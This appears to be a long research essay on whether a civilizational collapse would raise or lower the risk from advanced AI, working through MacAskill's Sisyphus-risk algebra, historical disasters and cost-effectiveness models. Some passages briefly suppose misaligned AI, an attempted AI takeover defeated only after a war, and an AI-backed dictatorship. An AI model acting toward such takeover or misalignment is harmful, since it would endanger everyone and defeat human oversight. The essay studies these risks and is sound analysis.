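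To estimate how often democracy arises, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. OscarD quickly checked the borderline cases. About four seemed to have developed democracy independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois in North America, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. OscarD calls this weak evidence, since it is hard to judge how democratic ancient societies were or whether they influenced each other. Democracy might also have appeared around the time of industrialization even without ancient examples.

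OscarD concludes that if more than a few dozen independent societies survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic features. A simple calculation supports this. If each of *n* societies has a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (70/74)^*n*, which is 49% for 12 societies and 86% for 36. On these figures, though, any particular society has only about a 5% chance, so the first to rebuild advanced AI would probably not be democratic unless democracy helped it get there.

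The 5% figure may be too low for two reasons. People in most of the 74 civilizations had never heard of democracy, whereas survivors would remember it. OscarD expects these memories to stay fairly strong for tens or hundreds of years in places such as Australia and New Zealand, though perhaps not for thousands. Democracies might also recover faster than their rivals. OscarD cites *Why Nations Fail*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries grow more in the long run when many people share political power.

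A passage about the same book in Tomasik's essay gives a reason to doubt that this would apply to a recovery. According to the theory, countries run for a small elite can also grow while they are far behind the most advanced technology. Rebuilders would be in that position for most of the recovery, because they would be copying methods invented before the collapse. An authoritarian government could therefore do well until it had caught up with the technology of 2026, and by then it might be close to building advanced AI. Tomasik also notes that China is technologically advanced but not a democracy. He considers technology more inevitable than democracy, because the threat of conflict forces societies to develop technology.

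*Democratic Resilience*, part of a literature review on societal collapse, reports that societies with more political participation tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. In recent decades, democracies have also generally handled crises better than other countries. The same post describes democracy as somewhat in decline today, so a recovering civilization might not have to be very democratic to match the world before the collapse.

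OscarD expects a recovered civilization to be democratic, though probably less so than today's, and predicts little change in values more generally. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting, but over several years communities whose members helped each other would probably survive better. Survivors would also pass on some moral beliefs, such as that slavery is wrong. OscarD thinks people in every age have tended to regard their own values as unusually good, so we should be cautious about making that claim for today's values, but still finds the case for real moral progress strong.

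David Denkenberger replied to OscarD that good values might return too late. A collapse could make the world more vulnerable to a permanent global totalitarian government, or people could build advanced AI while their values were still worse and pass those values on to it permanently. His team had earlier suggested that bad values might fade during the delay. That is more plausible for a hundred-year setback than for a ten-year one, because after ten years people could be making AI chips again while still feeling the fear and resentment caused by the collapse.

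Even if democracy returned, it would not guarantee coordination over AI. Today's fastest competition is largely between companies in one democracy. Democracy's main advantage is that the public can force a government to change course. Tomasik cites the protest against nuclear weapons on 12 June 1982, the largest political demonstration in American history at the time he wrote. He credits it with helping to turn President Ronald Reagan from very hawkish to dovish. But voters can also demand that their country win a race. Tomasik notes that a minority of writers think authoritarian governments could enforce safety rules more easily. The number of rivals and how much they feared each other would probably matter more than how each was governed.

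### Would the collapse serve as a warning?

Beckstead doubted that lessons from one danger carry over to another, though people often hope that a disaster will frighten survivors into preparing for something worse. People still cite the 1918 flu pandemic to argue for better protection against disease, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

Soeren Mindermann replied in the GiveWell comments that the flu was a poor test because it was not caused by countries failing to coordinate. He suggested that a catastrophe caused by such a failure might make people more willing to coordinate over other dangers. Beckstead wasn't persuaded, and wrote that coordination failures had contributed to many devastating wars without making countries much better at dealing with climate change.

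If Beckstead is right, the cause of the collapse would largely determine what people learned from it. After an extreme solar storm, governments would want stronger grids and spare transformers but would have no new reason to fear AI. After a cyberattack, they might limit AI systems that can break into computers, but they might also want better ones to defend themselves. After a war, each side would probably conclude that it should have been stronger. MacAskill has also raised the hope that a collapse would serve as a useful warning. OscarD agrees with him, but says the effect seems small and that greater suspicion between countries could outweigh it.

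Shared problems can also bring enemies together. Tomasik describes the 1954 Robbers Cave study, in which two hostile groups of campers began to cooperate once they had a problem that neither could solve alone. Chipmaking would be such a problem after a ten-year setback. Most governments would need help from abroad, because the companies that know how to make the most specialized machines and materials are in several countries. A country with an essential supplier could refuse to sell to anyone who rejected limits on AI. But governments that had just suffered from broken supply chains might try to make everything themselves, as China is trying to do with lithography machines.

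A collapse would also weaken some of the incentives that now make AI companies hurry. Investors would have lost their money, and a company without data centers would have no lead to protect. Countries often find it easier to agree on rules before anyone knows who will benefit from breaking them. They agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica in 1959 and nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, before anyone had much to give up. Governments recovering from a collapse might have a similar opportunity to agree on rules for AI before the first new chip factory opened.

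The opportunity to coordinate would be smaller after a ten-year setback than after a hundred-year one, because whoever held the surviving accelerators would already have a lead. After a hundred years, though, people might not see the need for rules until somebody had built a powerful system, and that developer would have a reason to oppose the rules.

### What happened after earlier disasters?

No past disaster closely resembles a global industrial collapse. The table gives the usual estimates of deaths, most of them collected by Beckstead, and some of the political effects.

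| Disaster | Share of people killed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 30% to 60% of Europe | Higher wages and more freedom for peasants in western Europe |
| First World War | 1% to 4% of the world | The League of Nations, then another world war |
| Flu pandemic of 1918 | 3% to 5% of the world | Gradual progress in tracking and preventing flu |
| Second World War | 2% to 4% of the world | The United Nations and a nuclear arms race |
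| Covid-19 | Less than 0.5% of the world | Competition for vaccines, then a limited pandemic agreement |

The Black Death is the most hopeful example. In the comments at GiveWell, Colin Rust pointed out that historians usually describe it as good for the survivors in western Europe. Workers were scarce and land was plentiful, so wages rose, peasants could move for better terms, and serfdom almost disappeared. Beckstead answered that the plague came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it cannot show whether that progress would survive a similar shock.

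The benefits were also uneven. England's rulers passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at pre-plague levels, and landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom. In many towns, mobs blamed Jews for the disease and murdered them. The improvement in western Europe depended on workers' ability to bargain, which a global industrial collapse might weaken. The plague killed people but left fields and tools intact, whereas a collapse would disable machines first, so there could be many hungry workers and very little working equipment. Whoever controlled a dam or a grain store would then have great power over everyone else.

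The 1918 flu and Covid-19 show that governments may learn only part of the lesson from a disaster, even when the same kind of danger returns. In the century between them, governments built laboratories and an international network to track new flu strains. But when Covid-19 arrived, many of them banned exports of masks and medical supplies, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement but left the difficult rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later. The United States, which was leaving the organization, did not take part.

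The world wars are a closer parallel to coordinating over AI. Tomasik mentions the founding of the United Nations as a possible case of disaster leading to cooperation, but he finds the opposite pattern stronger. He writes that wars usually cause more wars, and that the Second World War would not have happened without the First.

The nearest precedent for a second attempt at AI is the effort to control nuclear weapons after 1945. Governments had just been through a catastrophe, they had a new institution for cooperation, and they knew how destructive the new technology was. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, 22 years after the American proposal, when five countries already had nuclear weapons. If a collapse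 set AI back ten years, a similar delay would be too long, because new AI chips could be available before a treaty was.

The later treaties limited the danger, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the governments that negotiated them had working economies, diplomats and inspectors. Countries recovering from a collapse would have to rebuild that capacity too.

### Which countries would lead the second attempt?

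Beckstead and MacAskill worry that a catastrophe could hit democracies especially hard. OscarD thinks the reverse is more likely. In the main scenario of OscarD's essay, a country that is losing the race to superintelligence starts a war, which becomes nuclear and causes a nuclear winter. The United States, Europe, China, Russia, the Middle East and much of Africa all suffer very badly. Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa are likely to suffer least. They are far from likely targets, and the first three have small populations relative to the food their land can produce. The ocean also keeps coastal areas warmer and supplies fish.

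These regions are unusually democratic, so democracy might survive better than average. OscarD made the list of regions partly by asking AI models, but a study quoted in the essay also found Australia and New Zealand among the island nations most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight.

The list may not apply to a collapse in which sunlight isn't blocked. In that case, Moersdorf and colleagues project that most African countries would lose less of their harvest than the Americas. Australia might still do well, because it exports most of its wheat and could feed its people even after a large fall in production. But a country would need more than food security to lead in AI.

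Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and South Africa have about 165 million people in total, and none of them makes advanced chips. If a full chip industry needed 800 million people, as we guessed earlier when estimating recovery times, their population would have to grow almost fivefold. That would take about 160 years at 1% a year, even if none of them had died in the collapse. Other regions would also have time to recover, so the countries that came through the disaster best would not necessarily be the first to rebuild AI. They could still influence the outcome by preserving universities and democratic governments for others to learn from.

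After a ten-year setback, the United States and China would probably lead again. They have most of the accelerators and many of the engineers, although they would need machines and materials from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. Their rivalry would probably resume, but they might recover at very different speeds, and the one that restored its electricity first could be years ahead instead of months. It could use that time to be more careful, but its rival might be more tempted to attack its data centers before the gap became permanent.

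Nobody can say who would lead AI development a hundred years after a collapse. In 1926 Taiwan was a Japanese colony with an economy based largely on sugar and rice, and it now makes most of the world's advanced chips.

### Would people treat AI as a taboo or a prize?

If people blamed AI for the collapse, they might refuse to build it again. But they would first have to agree that it was to blame, which could be difficult with the records gone and several governments accusing each other. In a ten-year setback, many people might also be using surviving models for medical or engineering advice, which would make them less likely to reject the technology.

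A shared fear of AI could make up for some lost trust. Suppose each government in the example believed that if either rushed, both would end up 1 point worse off. Being careful would now be worth 3*q* − (1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 1, and rushing would be worth *q*. Being careful would be better whenever *q* was above a third, so two governments with only 40% trust in each other would no longer rush.

The taboos that followed earlier disasters have mostly been against using weapons, and governments have still kept them. After the gas attacks of the First World War, countries agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons against each other, but many kept stockpiling them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, even though none has used them in war for more than 80 years. This kind of restraint might not be enough for advanced AI. A misaligned system could cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding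 to use it as a weapon, so a taboo would have to stop people from building such systems at all.

An agreement not to build advanced AI would also have to hold everywhere. If ten governments could build it, and each had a 2% chance per decade of starting a secret project, the chance that none started one in a century would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. These numbers are invented, and inspections could improve the odds, especially while chips were scarce.

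Memories of what AI could do would also attract people to it, including investors hoping to repeat old successes. A society short of doctors and engineers could gain more than a rich one from machines that answer medical questions and write software. If the collapse had a natural cause such as a solar storm, people might remember AI mainly as part of the wealth they had lost. A government that wanted it back could then argue that caution should wait until society was richer.

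## Does it matter whether the collapse comes before or after advanced AI exists?

Timing matters a great deal, because a collapse after people had safely built advanced AI would force later generations to face a danger that humanity had already survived. An earlier collapse would only interrupt the first attempt, so it could raise the danger from AI, lower it or leave it about the same.

How much the timing matters depends on how much of the danger from AI remains when the collapse comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building advanced AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe on either attempt, and that people are certain to recover and try again.

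| When the collapse comes | AI risk still ahead without a collapse | AI risk ahead after a collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 10% | 10% | None |
| During the race, with about half the danger past | 5% | 10% | 5 points higher |
| After people have built advanced AI safely | 0% | 10% | 10 points higher |

A commenter on MacAskill's essay about Sisyphus risk made the same point in terms of value. If the transition to advanced AI carries a 10% risk, a world that has not yet gone through it is worth only 90% as much as a world that has, so preventing a setback matters more the further people are through the transition. A collapse in late 2026 would fall between the first two rows, because the race is under way but most of the danger people fear comes from systems more capable than today's.

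### A collapse during the race

The race to build superintelligence could cause the collapse. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational governments can still go to war when one of them cannot make a promise that the other will believe. A government about to build superintelligence would have this problem. It might sincerely promise not to use its advantage against its rivals. But nobody could punish it for breaking its word once it had won, so a rival with nuclear weapons might attack while it still could.

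MacAskill suggests that setbacks would be less likely if one broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI system, because fewer governments could then start a global war. He also warns that such a coalition would be terrifying if it were malevolent or incompetent. One commenter replied that trying to establish this control could provoke the war, because some leaders would rather keep their own power than live under a foreign government, even if they expected its AI to treat everyone well.

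The middle row of the table assumes that the remaining danger shrinks steadily during the race, but it might grow instead. If competition led companies to abandon their safety measures, the remaining risk could be 30%. A collapse followed by a second attempt with a 20% risk would then lower the danger from AI. But a war that grew out of the race would probably leave the survivors hostile and make the second attempt more dangerous too.

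A collapse at this stage might also leave behind the saved weights of a model that was almost advanced AI, along with incomplete research on how to control it. After a ten-year setback, somebody could restart that model on stored accelerators. Survivors would then resume the race to build advanced AI near its most dangerous point, possibly without the safety staff who had been testing the model.

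### How does the Sisyphus model work?

MacAskill models a collapse that comes after a success. He published the essay as an unfinished draft, having gone from the basic idea to the full text in about a day with heavy AI assistance. The algebra is correct and simple enough to check by hand, but the probabilities are illustrative assumptions.

The model has three inputs. The first attempt ends in an existential catastrophe with probability *p*₁. If people survive it, they later suffer a setback of a century or more with probability *q*. After a setback, they recover and make a second attempt, which ends in an existential catastrophe with probability *p*₂. If there can be only one setback, there are four possible outcomes.

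| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| The first attempt fails | *p*₁ |
| The first attempt succeeds and no setback follows | (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *q*) |
| The first attempt succeeds, a setback follows, and the second attempt succeeds | (1 − *p*₁) × *q* × (1 − *p*₂) |
| The first attempt succeeds, a setback follows, and the second attempt fails | (1 − *p*₁) × *q* × *p*₂ |

Adding the two rows that end in failure gives the total risk:

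*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) × *q* × *p*₂

The second term is the Sisyphus risk. In his main example, MacAskill uses Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk this century is about 17%. He assumes a 10% chance of a setback and the same 17% risk for the second attempt. The Sisyphus risk is then 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total to 18.4%. Ord's 17% includes risks other than AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war. With Ord's 10% estimate for AI alone, the Sisyphus risk would be 0.9 points.

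MacAskill suspects the second attempt would be more dangerous than the first, because he thinks today's society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If the first attempt carries a 5% risk, the second a 20% risk, and the chance of a setback is 10%, the Sisyphus risk is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20, or about 2 percentage points. That is about 40% of the first attempt's risk.

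The model proportionally raises risk estimates most for dangers that rarely kill everyone. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% this century. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war after advanced AI causes a setback, and a 10% existential risk in the second attempt. This adds 0.5 percentage points, bringing the total risk from nuclear war to about 0.6%, six times Ord's figure. A 10% chance of a setback from an engineered pandemic would add one percentage point to Ord's 3.3% for pandemics, a larger addition but a smaller proportional increase.

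All these examples assume that people recover. If they recover only with probability *r*, and never recovering counts as an existential catastrophe, the extra risk becomes (1 − *p*₁) × *q* × (1 − *r* + *r* × *p*₂). With *r* at 95%, the extra risk in the main example rises from 1.4 points to about 1.8. MacAskill thinks recovery is considerably more likely than 95%, so the increase should be smaller.

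### What if civilization collapsed more than once?

A second success would not rule out a second setback. To allow for any number of them, MacAskill assumes that every attempt has the same risk *p* and that every success has the same chance *q* of ending in a setback. Let *E* be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. It can happen on the first attempt, or people can succeed, suffer a setback and be back where they started, facing *E* again. So

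*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *E*

and solving for *E* gives

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*)

The eventual risk is the risk of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts, which is 1 / (1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*). The table shows the results for a 17% risk per attempt.

| Chance of a setback after each success | Total risk with at most one setback | Total risk with repeated setbacks | Expected attempts |
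|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 4.0 |

With a 10% chance of a setback, allowing for repeated collapses makes almost no difference. But if setbacks were nearly certain, people would keep repeating the attempt until one failed.

### When does preventing setbacks matter as much as making AI safer?

MacAskill also asks whether it is better to lower *p* or *q* by a percentage point. Differentiating the formula for *E* shows that a small cut in *p* reduces the eventual risk in proportion to 1 − *q*, while an equal cut in *q* reduces it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). Lowering *q* is therefore worth

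*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

times as much as lowering *p*. The two are equally valuable when *q* equals 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). If each attempt carries a 10% risk, this happens only when the chance of a setback reaches 91%. At a 50% risk per attempt, it happens at 75%.

Lowering *p* usually helps more than lowering *q*, because a lower *p* makes every attempt safer, while a lower *q* only avoids some of the later attempts. But preventing setbacks can still help considerably. When *p* and *q* are both 10%, lowering *q* by one percentage point helps a tenth as much as lowering *p* by one point. When *p* is 50% and *q* is still 10%, it helps more than a quarter as much. So someone who becomes more pessimistic about AI, at least up to a 50% risk, should give relatively more weight to preventing later setbacks.

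One commenter questioned whether equal cuts in percentage points are the right comparison, since doubling alignment research funding might instead reduce the risk by a certain proportion. If people can cut either probability by the same small proportion, lowering the chance of a setback, *q*, is worth *q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*) times as much as lowering the risk per attempt, *p*. With a 17% risk per attempt, the two cuts are worth the same when the chance of a setback is about 55%, compared with 86% for equal cuts in percentage points. Neither calculation includes what the cuts would cost.

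### Does one success predict the next?

The most serious objection to the model is that a successful first attempt might be evidence that later attempts would succeed too. A commenter named Simon illustrated this with two kinds of coin. A fair coin that lands heads once is no more likely to land heads again. But if a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which, landing heads once shows that it always will.

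Alignment might resemble the second coin. It may be solvable with enough data and effort, or impossible with current methods, and people are unsure which. If they succeeded once, they would know it was solvable, and a later civilization facing the same problem could solve it again. Alignment would then pose no Sisyphus risk.

Another commenter pointed out that most cases lie in between. People may be unsure whether the risk per attempt is high or low without thinking it must be 0% or 100%. If their average estimate is *p* and the variance of their estimates is *V*, the expected risk of a second attempt after one success is

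*p* − *V* / (1 − *p*)

The table applies this to four sets of beliefs, each with an average risk of 10%. It assumes that the second attempt happens under the same conditions as the first.

| Belief about the risk of each attempt | Risk of a second attempt after one success | Sisyphus risk if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Equally likely to be 5% or 15% | 9.7% | 0.9 points |
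| 90% likely to be 1%, 10% likely to be 91% | 1.9% | 0.2 points |
| 90% likely to be 0%, 10% likely to be 100% | 0% | None |

Ordinary doubt about the exact risk hardly changes the result. The objection is strong only if people think alignment is probably quite easy but might be almost impossible.

MacAskill agreed that the Sisyphus risk from misalignment should be lower than his simple model implies. He added that the same point weakens the case for alignment work today. If alignment is nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail, that work makes little difference, so people deciding what to do should focus on the cases in between. Someone else objected that a world where AI is almost sure to be safe still matters, because other catastrophes would then be the main threat to a good future. MacAskill also thinks pandemics depend more on chance than alignment does, so surviving one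 dangerous period would offer less reassurance about the next.

A second attempt to align advanced AI would take place under different conditions, however. The first might have succeeded because the leading company was unusually careful or had a long lead over its rivals. A collapse could remove both advantages and destroy much of the alignment research. One success would therefore be good evidence that alignment is possible, but weaker evidence that frightened, competing governments would achieve it after a collapse.

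### Would advanced AI prevent a collapse?

If AI made civilization much more resilient, *q* would be small and the Sisyphus risk would almost disappear. Tom Davidson, who works with MacAskill at Forethought, thinks this is likely. Robots can't be infected in a pandemic, and they need mines and energy but no farms. A few AI systems could also have the practical skills of almost every industry, so the death of human specialists would do less damage. He therefore thinks a 10% chance of a setback is too high. Lowering it to 2% would cut the Sisyphus risk in MacAskill's main example from 1.4 points to 0.3.

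Davidson's argument is strongest for pandemics, which kill people but leave machines intact. Robots would be more vulnerable than people to a solar storm or a cyberattack, because people can live for a while without electricity. His argument also requires enough robots to run mines and power stations. Advanced AI might exist for years before companies had built that many.

In his essay, MacAskill anticipates part of the objection. He thinks several governments might control superintelligent systems while still distrusting one another, and he expects AI to create some dangers while reducing others. It could improve disease monitoring but help more people design biological weapons. An arms race could produce much larger nuclear arsenals. Humans might defeat an attempted AI takeover only after a war that destroyed most of the grid. In his most speculative example, the public bans advanced AI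 after several near-disasters, birth rates keep falling, and the population becomes too small to maintain modern industry. Simon doubted that last example, because groups that kept having children would gradually replace those that did not.

The chance of a setback also depends on how long civilization stays vulnerable. At a constant risk of 0.2% a year, the cumulative chance would reach 10% after about 53 years. Settlements around other stars could eventually end the vulnerability, since one disaster would be very unlikely to reach them all. MacAskill thinks establishing them might take decades even with explosive industrial growth, because energy use could double about 40 times before civilization needed to expand beyond the solar system.

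### Could survivors keep the aligned systems running?

If a collapse came after people had built an aligned superintelligence, they might not have to solve alignment again. Davidson thinks survivors could very likely preserve its weights if they tried hard. For the first couple of decades, they could run it on existing hardware and ask it how to keep it running. It might tell them to copy its weights from SSDs to hard drives, then to something more durable, and help them work out the simplest way to repair or make chips.

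MacAskill's essay is much more pessimistic, but he imagines later generations finding machines that no longer work, while Davidson imagines survivors keeping them running. Under Davidson's plan, survivors would need a new source of chips before too few accelerators were left to run the AI, and half of those in constant use might fail within 7 to 17 years. That seems achievable if engineers were still alive and the AI could guide them, but less so if 99% of people had died and the survivors had no reliable electricity.

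Success would shorten a setback that might otherwise have lasted a hundred years. Survivors would already have an aligned system, which would give them the best possible help with rebuilding and could bring *p*₂ close to zero. But the group that controlled the system would have enormous power over everyone else, so an AI-backed dictatorship could still be a danger even after misalignment no longer was.

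### Is a century the right threshold?

MacAskill counts only catastrophes that set technology back at least a hundred years. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that losing even ten years could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, and that smaller setbacks are probably more likely. He adds that analysing them would require more detail about what people had lost.

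OscarD agreed that a hundred-year setback is not quite the right criterion. If people built aligned superintelligence and a catastrophe 150 years later set technology back by a century, they would still have the technology to align it. OscarD proposed counting any catastrophe that destroys every aligned superintelligence, however many years of progress it erases.

By that definition, a ten-year setback might often not count, because somebody would probably still have a copy of an aligned system. But smaller setbacks could still matter if they were common enough, even if each was much less dangerous. To use invented numbers, suppose a hundred-year setback has a 5% chance and leads to a second attempt with a 20% risk, while a ten-year setback has a 20% chance and leads to one with a 3% risk. For a civilization that has already succeeded once, the first adds 1 percentage point of risk and the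 second adds 0.6.

Cotton-Barratt also found that MacAskill's essay is inconsistent about when the first attempt ends. It defines the end as lasting safety, including reasonably good global government, but discusses catastrophes soon after the first advanced AI. A world that had achieved lasting safety would be much less likely to collapse. MacAskill acknowledged that he had missed this shift in meaning and said the first attempt should end when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence. He also acknowledged that alignment is not really all or nothing, so a catastrophe when it is only partly solved could be very harmful for similar reasons. Cotton-Barratt was not convinced that alignment would come before good global government, since either could make the other easier to achieve.

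### Why doesn't the model apply directly to an earlier collapse?

MacAskill's formula adds the danger of a second attempt to develop advanced AI (*p*₂) to the danger of the first (*p*₁). This is correct if people complete the first attempt and then have to make another. If a collapse comes before advanced AI, they never complete the first attempt, so the second replaces it. Assuming that recovery is certain, the risk from AI changes from *p*₁ to *p*₂.

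The timing can determine whether a collapse raises or lowers the risk from AI. With MacAskill's figures of 5% for the first attempt and 20% for the second, a collapse before advanced AI would raise the risk by 15 percentage points, and a collapse after a success would raise it by 20. If the two figures were swapped, an early collapse would lower the risk by 15 points, but a collapse after a success would still raise it by 5. A collapse after a success cannot lower the risk because people have already survived the first attempt.

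The effect of uncertainty about alignment also depends on when the collapse comes. If alignment is either easy or impossible, a collapse after a success adds little risk, because the success has shown that alignment is easy. If the collapse comes before anyone has succeeded, the second attempt would face the same unsolved question as the first, so the collapse would delay the answer without changing it. Survivors would also have no aligned superintelligence to preserve and no robot workforce to help them rebuild, so Davidson's two reasons for optimism would not apply.

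Humanity has already survived other dangers, though, and an early collapse could make it face them again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) models the period between when a civilization can first destroy itself and when it can settle other stars. For today's civilization, that period began with nuclear weapons in 1945. If the yearly chance of a collapse is *c* and the period lasts *N* years, the chance of getting through it is (1 − *c*)^*N*.

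One of Arepo's examples uses a yearly risk of 0.3% over a period of 155 years. About 80 of those years have passed, so today's civilization has roughly an 80% chance of getting through the remaining 75. After a collapse, survivors would eventually have to face all 155 years again, and their chance of getting through would be only 63%, even if they progressed as quickly as people did the first time.

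Arepo expects societies recovering from a collapse to progress more slowly, because earlier generations would have used the most accessible resources. They would therefore spend longer with weapons that could cause another collapse. If that period lasted 1.4 times as long, the chance of getting through it would fall to 52%. If it lasted four times as long, the chance would fall to 16%. A shortage of fuel or metal could therefore be very dangerous even if it only slowed recovery.

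The multipliers are guesses, and Arepo says it is hard to estimate them even to within a factor of ten. The model also assumes that a slower civilization would be just as likely to destroy itself each year, although it might have fewer weapons or have learned from the first collapse.

Arepo accepts that the argument would be irrelevant if AGI will arrive in not much more than a decade, will cause extinction if it goes wrong, and will solve every other problem if it goes well. But a collapse before AGI would still do harm, even if a safe AGI had been due soon. If AGI were ten years away and would end all other dangers, and the risk of collapse were 0.3% a year, today's civilization would have a 97% chance of reaching AGI without a collapse. Survivors of a collapse who had to repeat the roughly 90 years from the first nuclear weapons to AGI would have a 76% chance of getting that far without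 another collapse, and would then face the danger from AI itself.

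## How should this change the comparison between collapse risk and AI risk?

A collapse before advanced AI would lower the total risk of an existential catastrophe only if the second attempt at developing it were safer than the first. The second attempt would have to be about three times as safe if the first carries a 10% risk, but only slightly safer if the first carries a 50% risk. The collapse itself could also kill billions of people, and a small improvement in AI safety could lower the total risk just as much without those deaths.

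### When would a collapse lower the total risk?

Let *r* be the chance that civilization recovers from a collapse, *s* the chance that some other existential catastrophe happens before the second attempt, and *p*₂ the risk of the second attempt. Humanity would have to recover, avoid the other catastrophes and then build advanced AI safely, so the total risk after a collapse is

1 − *r*(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*₂) = (1 − *r*) + *r*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*₂)

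Without a collapse, the risk from AI is *p*₁. A collapse therefore lowers the total risk if

*p*₂ < 1 − (1 − *p*₁) / (*r*(1 − *s*))

The table shows how low the risk of the second attempt would have to be under three sets of assumptions about recovery.

| Risk of the first attempt | *r* = 99%, *s* = 1% | *r* = 95%, *s* = 2% | *r* = 80%, *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | Impossible | Impossible |
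| 10% | 8.2% | 3.3% | Impossible |
| 20% | 18.4% | 14.1% | Impossible |
| 50% | 49.0% | 46.3% | 30.6% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 86.1% |

"Impossible" means that even a perfectly safe second attempt would not make up for the chance of never reaching it. Under the middle assumptions, this is true whenever the first attempt's risk is below about 7%. If the two attempts are equally dangerous, a collapse always raises the total risk, because it adds the chance of non-recovery without making AI development safer.

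Whether a collapse would make an existential catastrophe more likely depends largely on the estimate of AI risk, because people disagree about that far more than about recovery. Toby Ord estimates the risk at 10%. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that the AI safety researcher David Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Two people could therefore agree on everything about collapse and still disagree about its effect on existential risk. With the middle assumptions, if the first attempt at developing AI carries Ord's 10% risk, the second would have to be two-thirds less risky for a collapse not to increase the overall risk. If the first attempt carries a 50% risk, a reduction of less than a tenth would be enough.

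The reason for a high estimate of AI risk matters as well as its size. A collapse would not change whether alignment is possible, so only other sources of danger, such as haste and poor testing, could differ between the attempts to develop AI before and after it.

Two people might both put the risk of the first attempt at 50%, but for different reasons. One blames all of it on recklessness. For a collapse to look helpful to this person, survivors would have to reduce the risk from 50% to 46%. The other thinks there is a 45% chance that alignment is impossible and, if it is possible, a 9% risk from recklessness. For this person, survivors would have to cut the 9% to about 2%, which is much harder. A collapse looks helpful mainly to people who think AI is dangerous because today's companies and governments are handling it badly, and who expect survivors to do better. The history of earlier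 disasters provides little evidence for that expectation.

Krueger's estimate also assumes that governments carry on as they are. If they slowed AI development or enforced safety rules, *p*₁ would fall, and the second attempt would have to be safer still for a collapse to look better.

### What does the formula leave out?

The formula leaves out deaths in catastrophes that are not existential. A collapse that killed half of the world's roughly 8 billion people would kill 4 billion. A 50% chance that AI kills everyone also means 4 billion expected deaths, so a collapse that removed this risk would be no better for people alive today. If the chance is 10%, the collapse would kill five times as many people as AI would be expected to. The collapse compares even worse if an AI catastrophe might leave most people alive.

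The formula also treats every future without an existential catastrophe as equally good. If the recovered civilization were crueller or less free, so that its future was worth only 90% as much, the formula would have to multiply *r*(1 − *s*) by 0.9. With a 50% risk in the first attempt, the second would need a risk below 40% instead of 46%. With a 10% risk in the first attempt, no second attempt could be safe enough. A better civilization would move the figures the other way, but that seems unlikely after an industrial collapse.

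### How did the 2021 model compare the two risks?

Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether charities would do more for the long-term future by preparing for a loss of industry or by funding more AI safety research. The preparations would help people survive a collapse, not prevent one. They include response plans, tested instructions for making hand tools and growing food, and a backup radio network. The network would cost about $5 million and have 10 long-distance stations and 4,000 receivers connected to printers, enough for 80% of the world's people to reach a receiver within a day without motor vehicles.

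The model has two versions. For the first, David Denkenberger chose most of the inputs and took the rest partly from a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. His co-author Anders Sandberg chose the inputs for the second. The table gives the two versions' averages for a near-total loss of industry.

| Input | Version with the poll | Sandberg's version |
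|---|---|---|
| Chance of the collapse per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years the preparations remain useful | 25 | 20 |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in a collapse | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss avoided by preparing | 40% | 3% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives the expected share of humanity's long-term potential that the preparations would save. This share is about 0.5% in the version with the poll and 0.004% in Sandberg's, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The full model runs thousands of calculations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, and also includes disasters that disable a tenth of the world's industry.

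The team compared a preparation programme costing about $40 million with adding to an expected $3 billion of AI safety spending. It found 88% confidence in one version and 50% in the other that the programme's last dollar would do more good than another dollar for AI safety. For the first dollars, the confidence was about 99% in both versions, because almost nobody had paid for any preparation.

These percentages are easy to misread. In Sandberg's version, preparation and AI safety are equally likely to be the better use of the last dollar, but AI safety is 20 times as cost-effective on average because it has a larger chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Someone who wants to do the most good on average would therefore choose AI safety. When Denkenberger and colleagues posted a draft on the EA Forum, a commenter called 99% to 100% confidence "crazy" if meant literally, and Denkenberger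 agreed that the wording should make clear it was a result of the model. The draft also says that AI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total.

### Could a collapse change AI risk in their model?

The model has no input for the effect of a collapse on AI. It estimates the value of preparing for lost industry and the value of AI safety research separately, then compares the results. Poll respondents could have considered AI when guessing how much potential a collapse would destroy, but nobody can separate that from the rest of their answers.

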